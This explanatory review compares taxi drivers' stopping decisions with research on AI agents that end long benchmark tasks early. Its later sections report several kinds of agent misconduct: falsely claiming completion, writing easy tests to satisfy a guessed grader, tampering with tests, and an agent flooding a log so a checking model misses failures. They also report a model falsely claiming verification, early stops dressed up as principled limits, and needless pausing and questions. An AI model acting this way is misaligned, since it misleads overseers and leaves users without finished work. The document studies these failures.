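Buchholz and colleagues trace the negative elasticities to drivers' breaks. Drivers spend more time between passengers as a shift goes on, but they don't travel much further to find the next one, so the researchers infer that most of the extra time is rest. A longer shift therefore includes more idle time, which lowers the driver's average wage. Predicting the wage from other drivers' earnings doesn't remove this bias, because a longer shift includes more rest whatever the day's pay.

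To see how much this matters, they applied the methods of the 1997 study and of Farber's later one to about 787,000 shifts and counted working time in several ways:

| Working time | Elasticity, Camerer and colleagues' method | Elasticity, Farber's method |
|---|---|---|
| The whole shift | −0.68 | 0.52 |
| Leaving out waits beyond 30 minutes | −0.37 | 0.97 |
| Leaving out waits beyond 10 minutes | 0.05 | 1.51 |
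| Trips plus the average wait for that time, place and driver | 0.42 | 1.87 |

The top row shows that the 1997 method still gives a strongly negative figure when applied to modern electronic records. Much of the gap between the two studies must therefore come from their methods, especially Farber's fuller controls for the day, the season and the driver, rather than from bad handwriting in the old samples.

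The lower rows show that excluding breaks can reverse the sign of the elasticity, though these rows may overcorrect. A wait of more than 10 minutes can be a break or a fruitless search for a passenger, and searches are longer on slow days. Leaving out all these waits makes slow days look shorter, which raises the estimated elasticity. The largest figures in the table are also well above the 0.64 to 0.93 that Buchholz and colleagues estimate from their full model of drivers' decisions.

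They explain the effect of recent earnings by where trips end. A long fare from Manhattan to Queens pays well, but it leaves the driver where passengers are scarce. Compared with trips within Manhattan, earnings were about $11 an hour higher during a trip to Queens and about $10 an hour lower on the next one, including the search for a passenger. A driver near the end of a shift who has just made such a trip has a good reason to go home that is unrelated to having earned enough.

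Thakral and Tô had controlled for the neighbourhood where each trip ended, which reduced their estimate for the eighth hour by more than a third. Buchholz and colleagues separated income by the kind of area where the trip ended. Income earned in the eighth hour made drivers much more likely to stop if it came from trips to areas with poor prospects, and less likely to stop if it came from trips to areas with good prospects. An income target can't explain this difference, since a dollar counts towards the target wherever the passenger gets out.

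Results from the seventh hour are harder to reconcile with their account. Income from trips to good areas raised the chance of stopping, while income from trips to poor areas had no clear effect. If location were the whole explanation, the pattern would be reversed. The two teams also disagree about whether high recent earnings usually predict higher earnings to come, as Thakral and Tô find, or lower earnings, as Buchholz and colleagues find.

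Buchholz and colleagues also simulated drivers who have no target and weigh future pay against fatigue. Analysed with the 1997 method, the simulated shifts gave an elasticity of −0.60, while a matching analysis of real shifts gave −0.19, so a negative elasticity doesn't prove that drivers have a target. One objection is that real drivers might slow down when they reach a target instead of going home, and the slowdown would look like ordinary fatigue in the simulation, which copies the real pattern of earnings. The researchers checked for this and found that drivers who had earned more after the same number of hours did not go on to work shorter shifts.

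*Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows*, a study from Singapore, supports the other side. It treats bookings that fall through as unexpected losses of income and finds that drivers' responses fit income targeting, both on average and across income levels. Failed bookings have an advantage over lucky fares as evidence because the change in income doesn't come from a long trip to a distant suburb. They are still imperfect, since a driver whose passenger never appears is also in a different place from where the trip would have ended.

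### Changing pay on purpose

Experiments avoid many of these problems because the researcher decides who gets higher pay. In 2007, Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette reported a field experiment that raised bicycle messengers' commission rate. The messengers worked more overall when the rate was high, but did less within a working day. Crawford and Meng describe this drop as reduced effort, while Farber describes it as fewer hours. Fehr and Goette took the drop as evidence of reference-dependent preferences.

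Fatigue could also explain the drop in daily effort, since someone who works more days may have less energy for each. The drop fits an earnings target that stays fixed or adjusts slowly better than it fits Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. The messengers knew about the raise in advance, and under that theory an expected raise should lift the target along with the pay.

Angrist, Caldwell and Hall, in *Uber vs. Taxi*, offered random samples of Uber drivers in Boston a lease that removed the company's share of each fare. The drivers worked substantially more, with a labor supply elasticity of about 1.2. Uber driving is often a second job, so some of the extra hours may have replaced other paid work. Like the messengers, the drivers knew the terms beforehand, so the result is evidence against fixed targets but not against targets based on expectations.

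To test whether expectations set the reference point, researchers have to change what people expect or give them unexpected money. Johannes Abeler and colleagues changed expectations in a 2011 laboratory experiment on effort. Farber cites their results as support for expectations as the reference point, as do Crawford and Meng. Thakral and Tô suggest that timing may help explain the mixed results of later laboratory experiments, because each relies on an assumption about how quickly people adopt a new expectation. If participants haven't yet absorbed what the experimenter told them, the experiment tests a target they aren't using.

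In *Toward an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labor Supply*, first circulated in 2014 and published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, Steffen Andersen and colleagues gave market vendors in India unexpected cash in the morning. The vendors did not respond as they would have if they were working toward a fixed daily target. Their targets may have adjusted during the day. At the speed Thakral and Tô estimate for cab drivers, nine tenths of the surprise would have worn off by the early afternoon.

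Studies of other occupations that rely on natural changes in pay have equally mixed results. Thakral and Tô list studies in which California pear packers and Hawaii swordfish fishermen worked less when pay rose, and others in which Florida lobster fishermen and Stockholm cab drivers worked more. More stadium vendors turned up for baseball games when they could expect to earn more. Vendors make that decision before the day's work begins, so it doesn't show whether a vendor who has done well by the middle of a game would leave early.

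### What each side can still claim

Critics of target earning have the stronger case on how workers respond to better pay in general. Workers who know about a raise in advance usually work more, and New York's drivers also worked longer on days that were unexpectedly busy across the city. Very few drivers are close to the elasticity of −1 that a strict daily target implies. But the critics have not shown that income earned during a shift has no effect on when drivers stop. Farber's early study found no significant effect, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule one out, and the location of the last trip doesn't explain the pattern in the seventh hour.

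Supporters can still argue for a smaller effect, in which recent earnings make workers slightly more likely to stop, but the influence fades within hours. The Singapore results and the messengers' lower daily effort support this view. But supporters can no longer treat a negative daily elasticity as evidence on its own, since breaks alone can produce one.

The dispute is now mostly about what a driver could expect to earn by continuing, which trip records don't show directly. Surprise bonuses late in a shift, paid at random and without moving the driver across the city, would show whether drivers stop because they have reached an earnings target or because they expect to earn little by continuing. The messengers' commission, the Uber leases and the vendors' morning cash were not bonuses of this kind.

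## When agents stop and what they have just done

Researchers can better estimate what an AI agent would have achieved by continuing than what a taxi driver would have earned by staying out, because they can give one model the same task several times and see what the runs that kept going achieved. Zheng and colleagues made this comparison using recorded runs from AutoLab and FrontierSWE, two benchmarks that give agents hours to work and grade their attempts along the way.

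### The two benchmarks

Each task in *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a working program that leaves plenty of room for improvement. In one two-hour task, the agent has to speed up attention, a calculation at the core of language models. The starting program takes about 750 milliseconds, and a human-written reference solution takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 cut the time to 18 milliseconds through 44 rounds of editing and measuring over about 40 minutes. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation script once and then stopped.

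AutoLab scores speed on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100. The starting program gets 0 and the reference solution gets 50, so an agent that matches the reference can still gain up to 50 points. With the times above, each halving of the running time adds about 17 points, and a program that runs in 18 milliseconds scores about 93.

FrontierSWE's tasks are larger. The examples in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* include rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language and training a model to forecast the weather. Each model attempts each task five times.

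Zheng and colleagues ran seven models three times on each AutoLab task. They removed runs with technical interruptions or incomplete records, which left 665 of 756. Agents save their work as they go, and the researchers graded almost every saved version, so they could track each run's best score over time.

The FrontierSWE data came from 1,517 public runs by nine models. Most of the analysis relies on the 724 runs that show every grade, which include 131 from Claude Fable 5.1 but only 11 from an experimental DeepSeek model. Within this subset, no run by the DeepSeek model or Kimi K3 contained more than one submission, so their runs reveal little about what happens between submissions.

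### How early the runs ended

On AutoLab, the agent ended 65.6% of runs itself, after using a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour cap, after a median of 53% of the allowed time. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) notes that FrontierSWE tells agents how long they have, so ignorance of the limit doesn't explain the early endings there.

FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, so some of its early endings could be crashes. But in 98.5% of the runs that ended early, the agent had submitted work for grading in the last 5% of the run, which suggests that it was handing in its work rather than crashing.

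Models vary widely around these averages. GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its AutoLab runs itself and typically used 21% of the time budget, or 25 minutes of a two-hour task. GLM-5.2 ended only 38% of its runs itself and typically used the whole budget.

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the agents' final messages on AutoLab with simple text-matching rules. When the agent had ended the run, 86.7% of the messages claimed completion. About 11% of these endings weren't decisions to stop. Sometimes the agent announced its next step without requesting a tool, which ended the loop. In other cases, it wrote a tool request as ordinary text or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Without these cases, the share of runs that agents chose to end falls from 66% to about 58%.

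Agents rarely gave time as a reason for stopping. Only 3.4% of the final messages mentioned it, and agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of all runs.

About a quarter of the messages claimed that the agent had reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or the point of diminishing returns. These claims were somewhat informative. For 24% of the runs that made them, the same model did better in another run on the same task, compared with 46% of the runs that made other completion claims.

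### What comes just before a stop

As with cab drivers, pooling all the runs could make differences between models or tasks look like effects of progress. Zheng and colleagues therefore divided each budget into steps of 2.5%, which is three minutes of a two-hour task or half an hour on FrontierSWE, and compared only runs by the same model, on the same task, in the same step. These sibling runs differ only in what has happened so far. One may have improved ten minutes ago and another an hour ago, and the researchers could see which was more likely to stop next.

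Agents were less likely to stop the longer they had gone without an improvement, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they stopped because they were stuck. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement cut the odds of stopping by about 41% on AutoLab and 35% on FrontierSWE.

Whether an agent had just submitted something mattered more to stopping than whether it had just improved its score. The two overlap, because a run that has just improved has also just submitted something. When Zheng and colleagues added the time since the last graded submission to the comparison, the time since the last improvement no longer predicted stopping. A recent submission still did, whether or not it had raised the score.

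The submission right before a stop was in fact unusually unlikely to be an improvement. It set a new best score only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other submissions in the same runs. The share of submissions that led to a stop within one step shows the same thing from the other side:

| Result of the submission | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|
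| New best score | 6.2% | 16.7% |
| Same score as before | 15.6% | 22.9% |
| Different score, but not a new best | 13.8% | 28.1% |

After adjustment for the model, the task and the stage of the run, agents on AutoLab were still less likely to stop immediately after a new best score. On FrontierSWE, that difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion, but agents were more likely to stop after repeating their previous score. Agents may therefore respond a little to a failed attempt, but they don't seem to respond to how long they have gone without success.

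An agent may deliver its work because it has already decided to stop, in which case delivery doesn't cause the stop. About a fifth of the saved versions on AutoLab had descriptions that sounded like the agent was wrapping up. Agents stopped within one step after 31.2% of those versions, but after only 4.6% of the others. Recent improvement also no longer predicted stopping on AutoLab when the analysis used only information at least five minutes old. The finding is therefore stronger as a description of how runs end than as an explanation of why they end. It is still evidence against the idea that agents typically work until they stop making progress.

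The score itself also had little influence. Once the comparison accounted for delivery, being 10 points ahead of a sibling run had no detectable effect on the chance of stopping. The one exception was on FrontierSWE, where a submission that passed the median final score of other models raised the chance of stopping in the next step by 7.2 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.3 to 12.8). Passing the 75th percentile had no clear effect, and neither did passing the median on AutoLab.

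### What the stopped runs could still have gained

In the recorded runs, stretches without improvement helped to predict when the next improvement would come, and the room left for improvement helped to predict how large it would be. The stopping model from Zheng and colleagues assumes both relationships.

If a run has a 10% chance of setting a new best in the next step, doubling the time since its last improvement would lower that chance to about 9.3% on AutoLab and 7.6% on FrontierSWE. The AutoLab effect is small enough that it could be zero, though it is clearer on the 31 tasks with the most complete grading. Improvements that came after a long time without one were not smaller on either benchmark.

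Headroom did affect the size of improvements. Sibling runs share the same reference level, so a run 10 points behind another has 10 points more headroom. When the run behind improved, its jump was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab, where the average jump was 14.2 points, and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE, where the average was 9.9. Over the next tenth of the budget, it gained 2.4 points more than its sibling on AutoLab and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE.

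Part of this is arithmetic, since a run at 95 out of 100 can't gain 10 points. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison for mid-range runs, those above 5 points and below the 75th percentile of other models' final scores. Runs that were 10 points behind still gained about 1.5 more points on AutoLab and 1.4 more on FrontierSWE over the next tenth of the budget, a difference of roughly half the average gain for runs in this range.

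Much of the rest looks like catching up. New bests tended to land near the level that sibling runs reached, as if the lagging run had found a trick that the others already used. AutoLab runs above the 75th percentile gained only 0.8 points on average in the next tenth of the budget. An agent working alone can't see what other runs have reached, so it would have to estimate how much it could still improve. Agents rarely seem to do this well, since their scores barely influence whether they stop.

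Runs that resembled a stopped run but kept working gained a further 4.8 points on AutoLab (uncertainty range 2.2 to 7.7) and 7.2 on FrontierSWE (4.6 to 9.3). The AutoLab gain depends on how closely the runs' scores must match. It rises to 6.6 points when scores must be within 2 points of each other instead of 5, and falls to 3.8 when they can differ by up to 10.

All this evidence comes from recordings, however, and nobody made the stopped agents continue. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It took finished work from full-length runs on two four-hour engineering tasks and gave it to new runs for one more hour. The extra hour added half a point on average, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

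The two results are compatible because extra time helps less later in a run. On the same two tasks, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and by 2 in the last quarter. An agent that stops a third of the way through, as many did on AutoLab, gives up more productive time than one that stops near the end. The matched gains also depend on the benchmark keeping a run's best score. OWE-Bench grades the last submission, and on an aircraft design task, some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one.

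### How early endings change the curves

Researchers often plot average score against time, and the line usually flattens. It is tempting to conclude that the agents are running out of improvements, but some of the flattening comes from agents that have already stopped. A stopped run's best score no longer changes, so

slope of the curve = share of runs still working × average rate of gain in those runs.

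Zheng and colleagues compared the AutoLab runs between 10% and 35% of the budget with the runs from 60% to the end. The share of runs still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44. In those runs, the rate of gain fell from 98.3 to 20.5 points, measured as what a run would gain if it kept up that rate for the whole budget. Together, these changes cut the slope from 79.7 to 9.1.

That is a drop by a factor of almost 9. Runs ending contributed a factor of 1.8, and slower progress in the remaining runs contributed a factor of 4.8. Because the factors multiply, Zheng and colleagues used logarithms to divide the drop between them, attributing 28% to runs ending and 72% to slower progress. The 28% may be too low, because two of the fastest-improving models were also the earliest to stop. When their runs end, the average rate of gain among the remaining runs falls, and that fall is included in the 72%.

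Early endings also affect which model looks best. The two right-hand columns below rank the AutoLab models by points gained after the first 5% of the budget:

| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median budget used | Rank per unit of declared budget | Rank per unit of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 3 | 4 |
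| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 7 | 2 |

Zheng and colleagues checked whether models rank high in the last column only because they stop after the easy gains. They compared the models between 5% and 20% of the budget, when at least 77% of every model's runs were still going. Gemini still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third, so both models were quick, and they ranked lower on the declared budget mainly because they stopped early.

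Staying longer doesn't guarantee a good score either. Xu and colleagues, who tested an earlier set of 17 models on AutoLab, did conclude that persistence in measuring and revising predicted success better than the quality of the first attempt. The best of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, took a median of 57 steps per run, while the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took 12. But success can also lead to persistence, since an agent that keeps finding improvements has a reason to carry on. Some agents also used all their time and achieved nothing. On AutoLab's four tasks for graphics processors, DeepSeek V4 Pro timed out in 9 of 12 runs after fewer than ten actions, having spent the time on long chains of reasoning.

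A benchmark that doesn't let agents leave offers a useful contrast. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, and according to Zheng and colleagues its harness refuses early stops. The average score follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where t is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. This curve also flattens, so agents do slow down even when they can't quit. Yet the later hours still paid. Each model made between 31% and 43% of its gain from hour 2 to hour 12 after hour 6. Steady progress would have put 60% there. The GPT models, whose relative on AutoLab was among the first to stop, had the largest late shares. The models, tasks and harness all differ from AutoLab's, so this is only a hint of what GPT-5.5 gave up by leaving.

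### Newer models

Some successors to the models in the AutoLab data behave very differently. Cole and colleagues ran fourteen models eight times on each of 26 engineering tasks, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents ended 91% of the runs with their own final submission, but many of those submissions came close to the limit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used 95% of their time on average, Claude Fable 5.2 used 86% and Claude Opus 5.5 used 75%. Inkling used 8% and scored close to zero.

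GPT-5.5's tendency to stop after a fifth of the budget is therefore not a lasting trait of GPT models. The change could come from the models' training, the harness or the tasks, since all three differ between AutoLab and OWE-Bench. Time used is also a rough measure of effort. Under the longer time limits, the two Claude models that Cole and colleagues studied most closely spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish.

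Cole and colleagues also varied the time limit, from 1/128 of each task's full time to all of it. Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of the time at every limit, and Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%. An agent that stopped after a fixed amount of work would have used a smaller share of a longer limit, so these models seem to plan their work around the limit. That fits poorly with the AutoLab runs, where agents hardly ever checked the clock. Opus 5.5 even scored higher on two tasks when it had eight hours instead of four, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four.

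The models' ranking also depends on the time limit. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. Fable 5.2 tied Astra at a quarter of the full time and led by 10 points at the full limit. A ranking from a two-hour test may therefore not hold for a job that lasts all day.

### Other kinds of work

Outside research and engineering, agents also often stop with the work unfinished and say it is done. *DeployBench* (2026) asks agents to install and run the software behind research papers. Agents ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves and reported success in 60 of those 102. The differences between models resemble those on AutoLab. GPT-5.4-Mini ended 42 of its 47 failed runs itself, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 5 of 27.

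Agents also falsely claim completion late in runs. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, agents ended 279 attempts by declaring them done, but only 41 of these fully succeeded and 196 scored zero. In unsuccessful attempts, Gemini typically declared the task done after using 19% of its budget, and the Qwen model after using 94%. Making Gemini work longer might help, but Qwen had almost no budget left.

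In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents work through a patient's case step by step, most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped before the 150-action limit. Only 3% of these early stops came before the agent had done any work, and usually the agent started the case and left it partway through.

Agents seem to stop early more often on larger jobs. *SkillHorizon* (2026) counted failed final answers that agents gave with less than a quarter of the work done and more than 60% of their allowance unused. The rate rose from 2.4% in the benchmark's 64K workload band to 47.5% in its 1M band. A shortage of attempts doesn't explain these stops, because the agents had most of their attempts left.

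Agents can also keep working after they have succeeded, and the main evidence for this comes from bug fixing. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracked when coding agents first produced a patch that passed the benchmark's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, Qwen3-Coder's first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that ever found a correct patch. Across all the models and settings, the figure ranged from 38% to 82%. The agents kept working after they had a correct patch, and newer models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did the same.

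Some of that extra work is reasonable, because an agent that can't see the benchmark's tests has to check the patch itself. But the benchmark gives no credit for improving a patch that already passes, and further edits can break it. An agent that always worked longer would do better on many AutoLab tasks but could do worse on this benchmark.

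## The finish lines agents set for themselves

When an agent can't see a benchmark's tests, or its task has no tests, it has to decide for itself what would show that the work is done. Often it can't check the user's goal directly. For example, a developer who asks for a tool to import customer files wants it to handle files that nobody has sent yet, which the agent can't test. So the agent checks something it can observe and stops when that check succeeds. This works if the check is nearly as demanding as the goal. If the check is much easier, the agent stops before it has met the user's goal.

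### Tests the agent writes itself

Yuqian Fu describes this pattern in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (2026). While training and evaluating large models, Fu noticed coding agents reasoning about which tests an evaluation would probably run. The agents then wrote a couple of easy tests and declared the task done as soon as those passed, even though the code ignored unusual inputs and did not meet the real requirement. Agents doing office work behaved similarly. They guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, handed back something that barely met it, although they could have done considerably better.

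This is one engineer's observation, not a controlled experiment. Fu also thinks the problem tends to get worse as models become more capable, and considers the cause unclear.

Fu takes an example from MONA, a Google DeepMind project, that shows how little such a test can establish. An agent in training has to write a test and then the code. It learns to write a test that checks only whether a function returns an empty list when given an empty list, and then a function that always returns an empty list. If the function was meant to sort numbers, it would return an empty list even when given 3, 1 and 2. The test is correct, because an empty list does sort to an empty list, and the function passes it but would fail almost any other test.

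Passing a test is stronger evidence that work is correct when the test catches more wrong attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that half of an agent's first attempts are right and that right attempts always pass. With a thorough test that catches nine in ten wrong attempts, 55 out of 100 attempts pass and 50 of those are right, so an attempt that passes has a 91% chance of being correct. With an easy test that catches only one in ten, 95 pass and 50 of those are right, so the chance is 53%, barely higher than the 50% before the test. An agent that treats the easy pass as proof will stop even though there is a 47% chance that something still needs fixing.

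An agent can write an easy test without thinking about an evaluation. The same model writes the code and the test, so an agent that forgot about negative numbers in the code will probably forget them in the test too. Fu's agents seem different, because their reasoning mentioned the evaluation before they wrote the tests.

Self-made checks don't have to be code. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a researcher who asked Claude to confirm which model had produced a set of transcripts. A note in the dataset named Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researcher doubted it. Claude sent a sub-agent, a separate instance of the model, to trace a particular run. The sub-agent couldn't settle the question from that run and offered Opus 4.7 as a guess. Claude then checked some side facts that were easy to confirm, such as what a codename stood for, and on that basis told the researcher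 that it had itself verified the answer as Opus 4.7. A colleague who had made the dataset later said that the model was Haiku 4.5, as the note had stated.

### Milestones mistaken for the task

Long jobs contain many intermediate successes, and an agent can mistake one of them for the end. The Opus 4.8 system card describes a case from a three-day session in which the user wanted a live test of billing code they were changing. Claude was supposed to run a scan, then verify the arithmetic in a billing value and a line of the billing log. The scan mattered only because it would produce those figures.

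At turn 811, the user asked for the live test along with two other jobs. At turn 820, Claude listed the test as running a scan and documenting the result, which left out the billing figures the test was meant to capture. At turn 848, it scheduled the scan for after the tests passed. Claude returned to billing by turn 919, when it noted that the live test was still outstanding and suggested capturing the billing log line. At turn 958, it offered to run the scan from start to finish and capture the billing value.

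Claude had to deal with expired credentials, recurring server errors, broken builds and orphaned scans to get the scan to run. At turn 1082, it announced that the scan had completed successfully, reported its status and number of findings, and asked whether the user needed anything else. It had not looked at the billing output, and at turn 1083 the user had to explain again that they had wanted to test the billing log.

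Claude had described the goal correctly 124 turns before it stopped, so a misunderstanding of the request doesn't explain the mistake. Anthropic classes it as a failure to follow instructions, in which Claude lost track of a key goal. The obstacles may have contributed, because each one prevented the scan from running, and Claude could easily have come to see a running scan as success. By the gain-against-cost rule, this was a very bad place to stop, because reading a log line takes almost no effort and the scan had not served its purpose without it.

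In another session, a user asked Claude to watch a set of pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and fix any failures until all of them were ready to merge. Claude launched sub-agents and reported that it was monitoring the requests. But some sub-agents exited after a single exchange, and others read the wrong source and missed failures, so the user kept finding problems before Claude did. Claude later explained that it had been treating "agent spawned" as "agent watching". It had already written itself a reminder about this but hadn't followed it consistently. About 1,200 turns later, the user asked whether it was actually watching, and Claude admitted that the monitoring had lapsed. Claude may have treated launching the sub-agents as enough because monitoring has no obvious moment of success until the last request is ready.

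An agent can also shrink the task at the start and then finish the smaller version. One user wanted the Claude app to show which language it was using for dictation. Claude added this to the main chat screen but left out the screens for Claude Code, the company's coding tool, because it assumed they had no language setting. It then reported the job as done. When the user asked about the omission, Claude checked the code and found that its assumption was wrong. Unlike the billing report, Claude's summary had mentioned the missing screens, so the user could catch the gap.

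Anthropic picked these cases from problems that people had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. They show how an agent can lose sight of a goal, but not how often this happens.

### Guessing what a checker will accept

No user states every requirement, so an agent always has to guess at some of them. It can base its guesses on what the user needs or on what somebody will check. Going by what somebody will check usually sets a lower standard, because most checks cover only part of what the user wants.

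For example, an early training version of Opus 4.8 was asked to write a post in a business's social media scheduling tool. According to the instructions, a certain hashtag belonged in the post's signature, not its main text. Claude wondered whether to add the signature by hand. Then, although the task didn't mention a grader, it listed what "the grader" would probably check: that the text contained the discount code and the link, and that it contained no hashtags. A post with no signature would have passed every check on this list.

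In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, Anthropic found the model reasoning about graders in ways that departed from the task's stated intent, but saw no clear instances of such open speculation in the final model.

Small clues can lead an agent to guess that it is being evaluated. Fu describes a case from the coding company Cursor in which an agent had to fix a bug that users of the program jq had reported in 2019. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug because its copy of the software already contained the fix. It concluded that the task was probably an evaluation and looked for the existing fix instead of working one out.

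An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of what drives its behaviour, because the agent might mention a grader and then do what it would have done anyway. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* offers stronger evidence. It examines why models reach apparent success in ways the user didn't intend, and finds that for DeepSeek V4 Pro this behaviour depends causally on the model's beliefs about whether anyone is overseeing the work, how capable the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. This supports the part of Fu's account in which a guess about the grader changes what the agent does, but it doesn't establish that the guess also decides when a run ends.

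Sometimes the agent doesn't need to guess, because it already has the tests. *Building to the Test* (2026) discusses research by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, who found that some coding agents got near-perfect test scores even though the product they were asked to build was missing, hollow or not working. Passing the tests had replaced building the product as the goal, much as finishing the scan had replaced getting the billing figures.

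### How this differs from tampering

Agents sometimes cheat by tampering with the check itself. The US standards agency NIST cites researchers at the evaluation organisation METR, who saw models raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. Fu adds other familiar methods, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes, copying the expected answers into the code, or exiting the program before the tests can fail.

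The agents that Fu describes do none of this. Their tests run as written, and their code passes them. A monitor that looks for altered tests would find nothing wrong, and protecting the scoring code would not help either. The problem is what the tests leave out, so finding it takes a check that the agent did not design.

The boundary between cheating and stopping early is not always clear. Fu counts copying the expected answer into a function as cheating, but illustrates early stopping with a function that always returns an empty list, which is close to the same thing. The difference may be whether the agent also wrote the test.

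In one session with Opus 4.8, the harness used a second language model to prevent early endings. This checker read the last 400 kilobytes of the session's log and told Opus 4.8 to keep going if that portion showed failing tests. Opus 4.8 decided that the remaining failures did not reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large volume of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part of the log that the checker could read. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare. In the billing case, Claude had no check to evade and stopped one step short.

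### Needless questions, bedtime and principle

Agents sometimes stop early without claiming that the work is complete. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release told Anthropic that it hesitated too much and stopped early. The model often paused to ask unnecessary follow-up questions. It also had a habit of telling users to go to bed, which Anthropic calls "a strange recurring issue". The time of night has no bearing on whether a task has reached a sensible stopping point, and an agent can keep working while the user sleeps. Anthropic notes that none of this feedback was entirely new compared with earlier models, and that not all of it matched the company's own measurements.

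The card also briefly mentions a more troubling pattern. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The review noted that staff had prominently discussed Opus 4.8 stopping early and presenting the stop as "a principled limitation". It added that evidence from Opus 4.8's internal activity reportedly suggested the model was aware of the shortcut.

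If that is right, these stops differ from the billing case, where Claude seems to have lost track of the goal. Here the model would have registered that it was taking a shortcut and still given a respectable reason for stopping. But the only evidence is one sentence in which a language model summarises what employees had written, with no example or count. Anthropic called the review as a whole "broadly reasonable" but did not comment on this point.

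Opus 4.8 did much better on Anthropic's short tests of diligence. In one, Claude has to work out which value a program will use, and the code contains a trap, such as a function that silently caps the number it receives. To get the right answer, Claude has to follow the value through several files rather than guess from the names in the code. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was wrong 25% of the time. In another test, Claude has to summarise a coding session that was not fully successful. Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems in only 3.7% of its summaries.

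These results don't contradict the reports from users. Anthropic calls the tests "toy" evaluations and warns that they are less informative about long sessions, where such failures are most likely. The billing mistake came more than a thousand turns into a session, while the trap in the code test is only a few files deep. The summary test also measures whether the model is honest about unfinished work, not whether it is willing to finish it, because the request for a summary is meant to keep the model from going back to the task.

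### Agents with a stated target

If agents stop early because they choose easy finish lines, giving them a harder one might help. Researchers could test this by giving identical agents the same task and the same amount of time but different targets. In AutoLab's attention task, they could tell some agents to get the running time below 200 milliseconds and others below 100. If the first group tended to stop just under 200 while the second group kept going, the target would have caused the stops. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.

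The nearest evidence comes from *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which studies pairs of agents. One agent proposes solutions to an optimisation problem. The other plays the decision-maker and scores each proposal using a formula for how much that person would value it. In one version, the judging agent is given the highest possible score and instructions to end the conversation when a proposal reaches it. These agents still frequently ended the conversation before then, especially when the other agent was struggling to make progress.

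So a precise target did not reliably keep the agent working, even though the agent knew it was attainable. The researchers mention this as a practical difficulty in designing the conversations, and they did not compare different targets. The result also can't show whether agents stop because they have reached a target, since this target was the best possible score and an agent that reached it had no reason to continue.

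The researchers also considered telling the judging agent to continue until it was convinced that no better solution existed. They warn that this open-ended standard makes the evaluation less stable, because agents then differ more in when they decide to stop.

In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a language model restructures the loops in a program to make it run faster. It has no numerical target and issues a stop command when it sees no more promising changes. The researchers observed that it often stopped too soon, either just after achieving a large speedup or after failing several times in a row.

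An agent that stops after a large speedup appears to be satisficing, but the researchers attribute the stop to caution about a change that could undo the gain. If the harness kept a safe copy of the agent's best version, an agent that was only being cautious should keep working, while one that was satisfied should still stop.

These observations are also in some tension with the AutoLab recordings, in which agents were less likely to stop immediately after a new best score than after other submissions. But most new bests are not large improvements, and agents may react differently to an unusually large one. Neither set of runs had a stated target, so neither can replace the missing experiment.

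### Models from late 2026

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, are less likely than their predecessors to falsely claim that they have completed a task.

Agents still stop early. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers who use the model released in November 2026, warns that on long tasks with many steps the model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done. It may finish with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, or it may stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout.

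The two findings are compatible. An agent that ends with a list of the remaining work has stopped early without claiming to be finished. This is better for users than a false claim of completion, because they can see what is missing and tell the agent to continue.

Agents stop early more often when developers choose a low or medium effort setting, which makes the model think less and use fewer tokens. Anthropic recommends the high setting for long unattended runs. Developers therefore partly determine what counts as "enough", and may choose a lower setting to save money without realising that it also makes the agent more likely to leave work undone.

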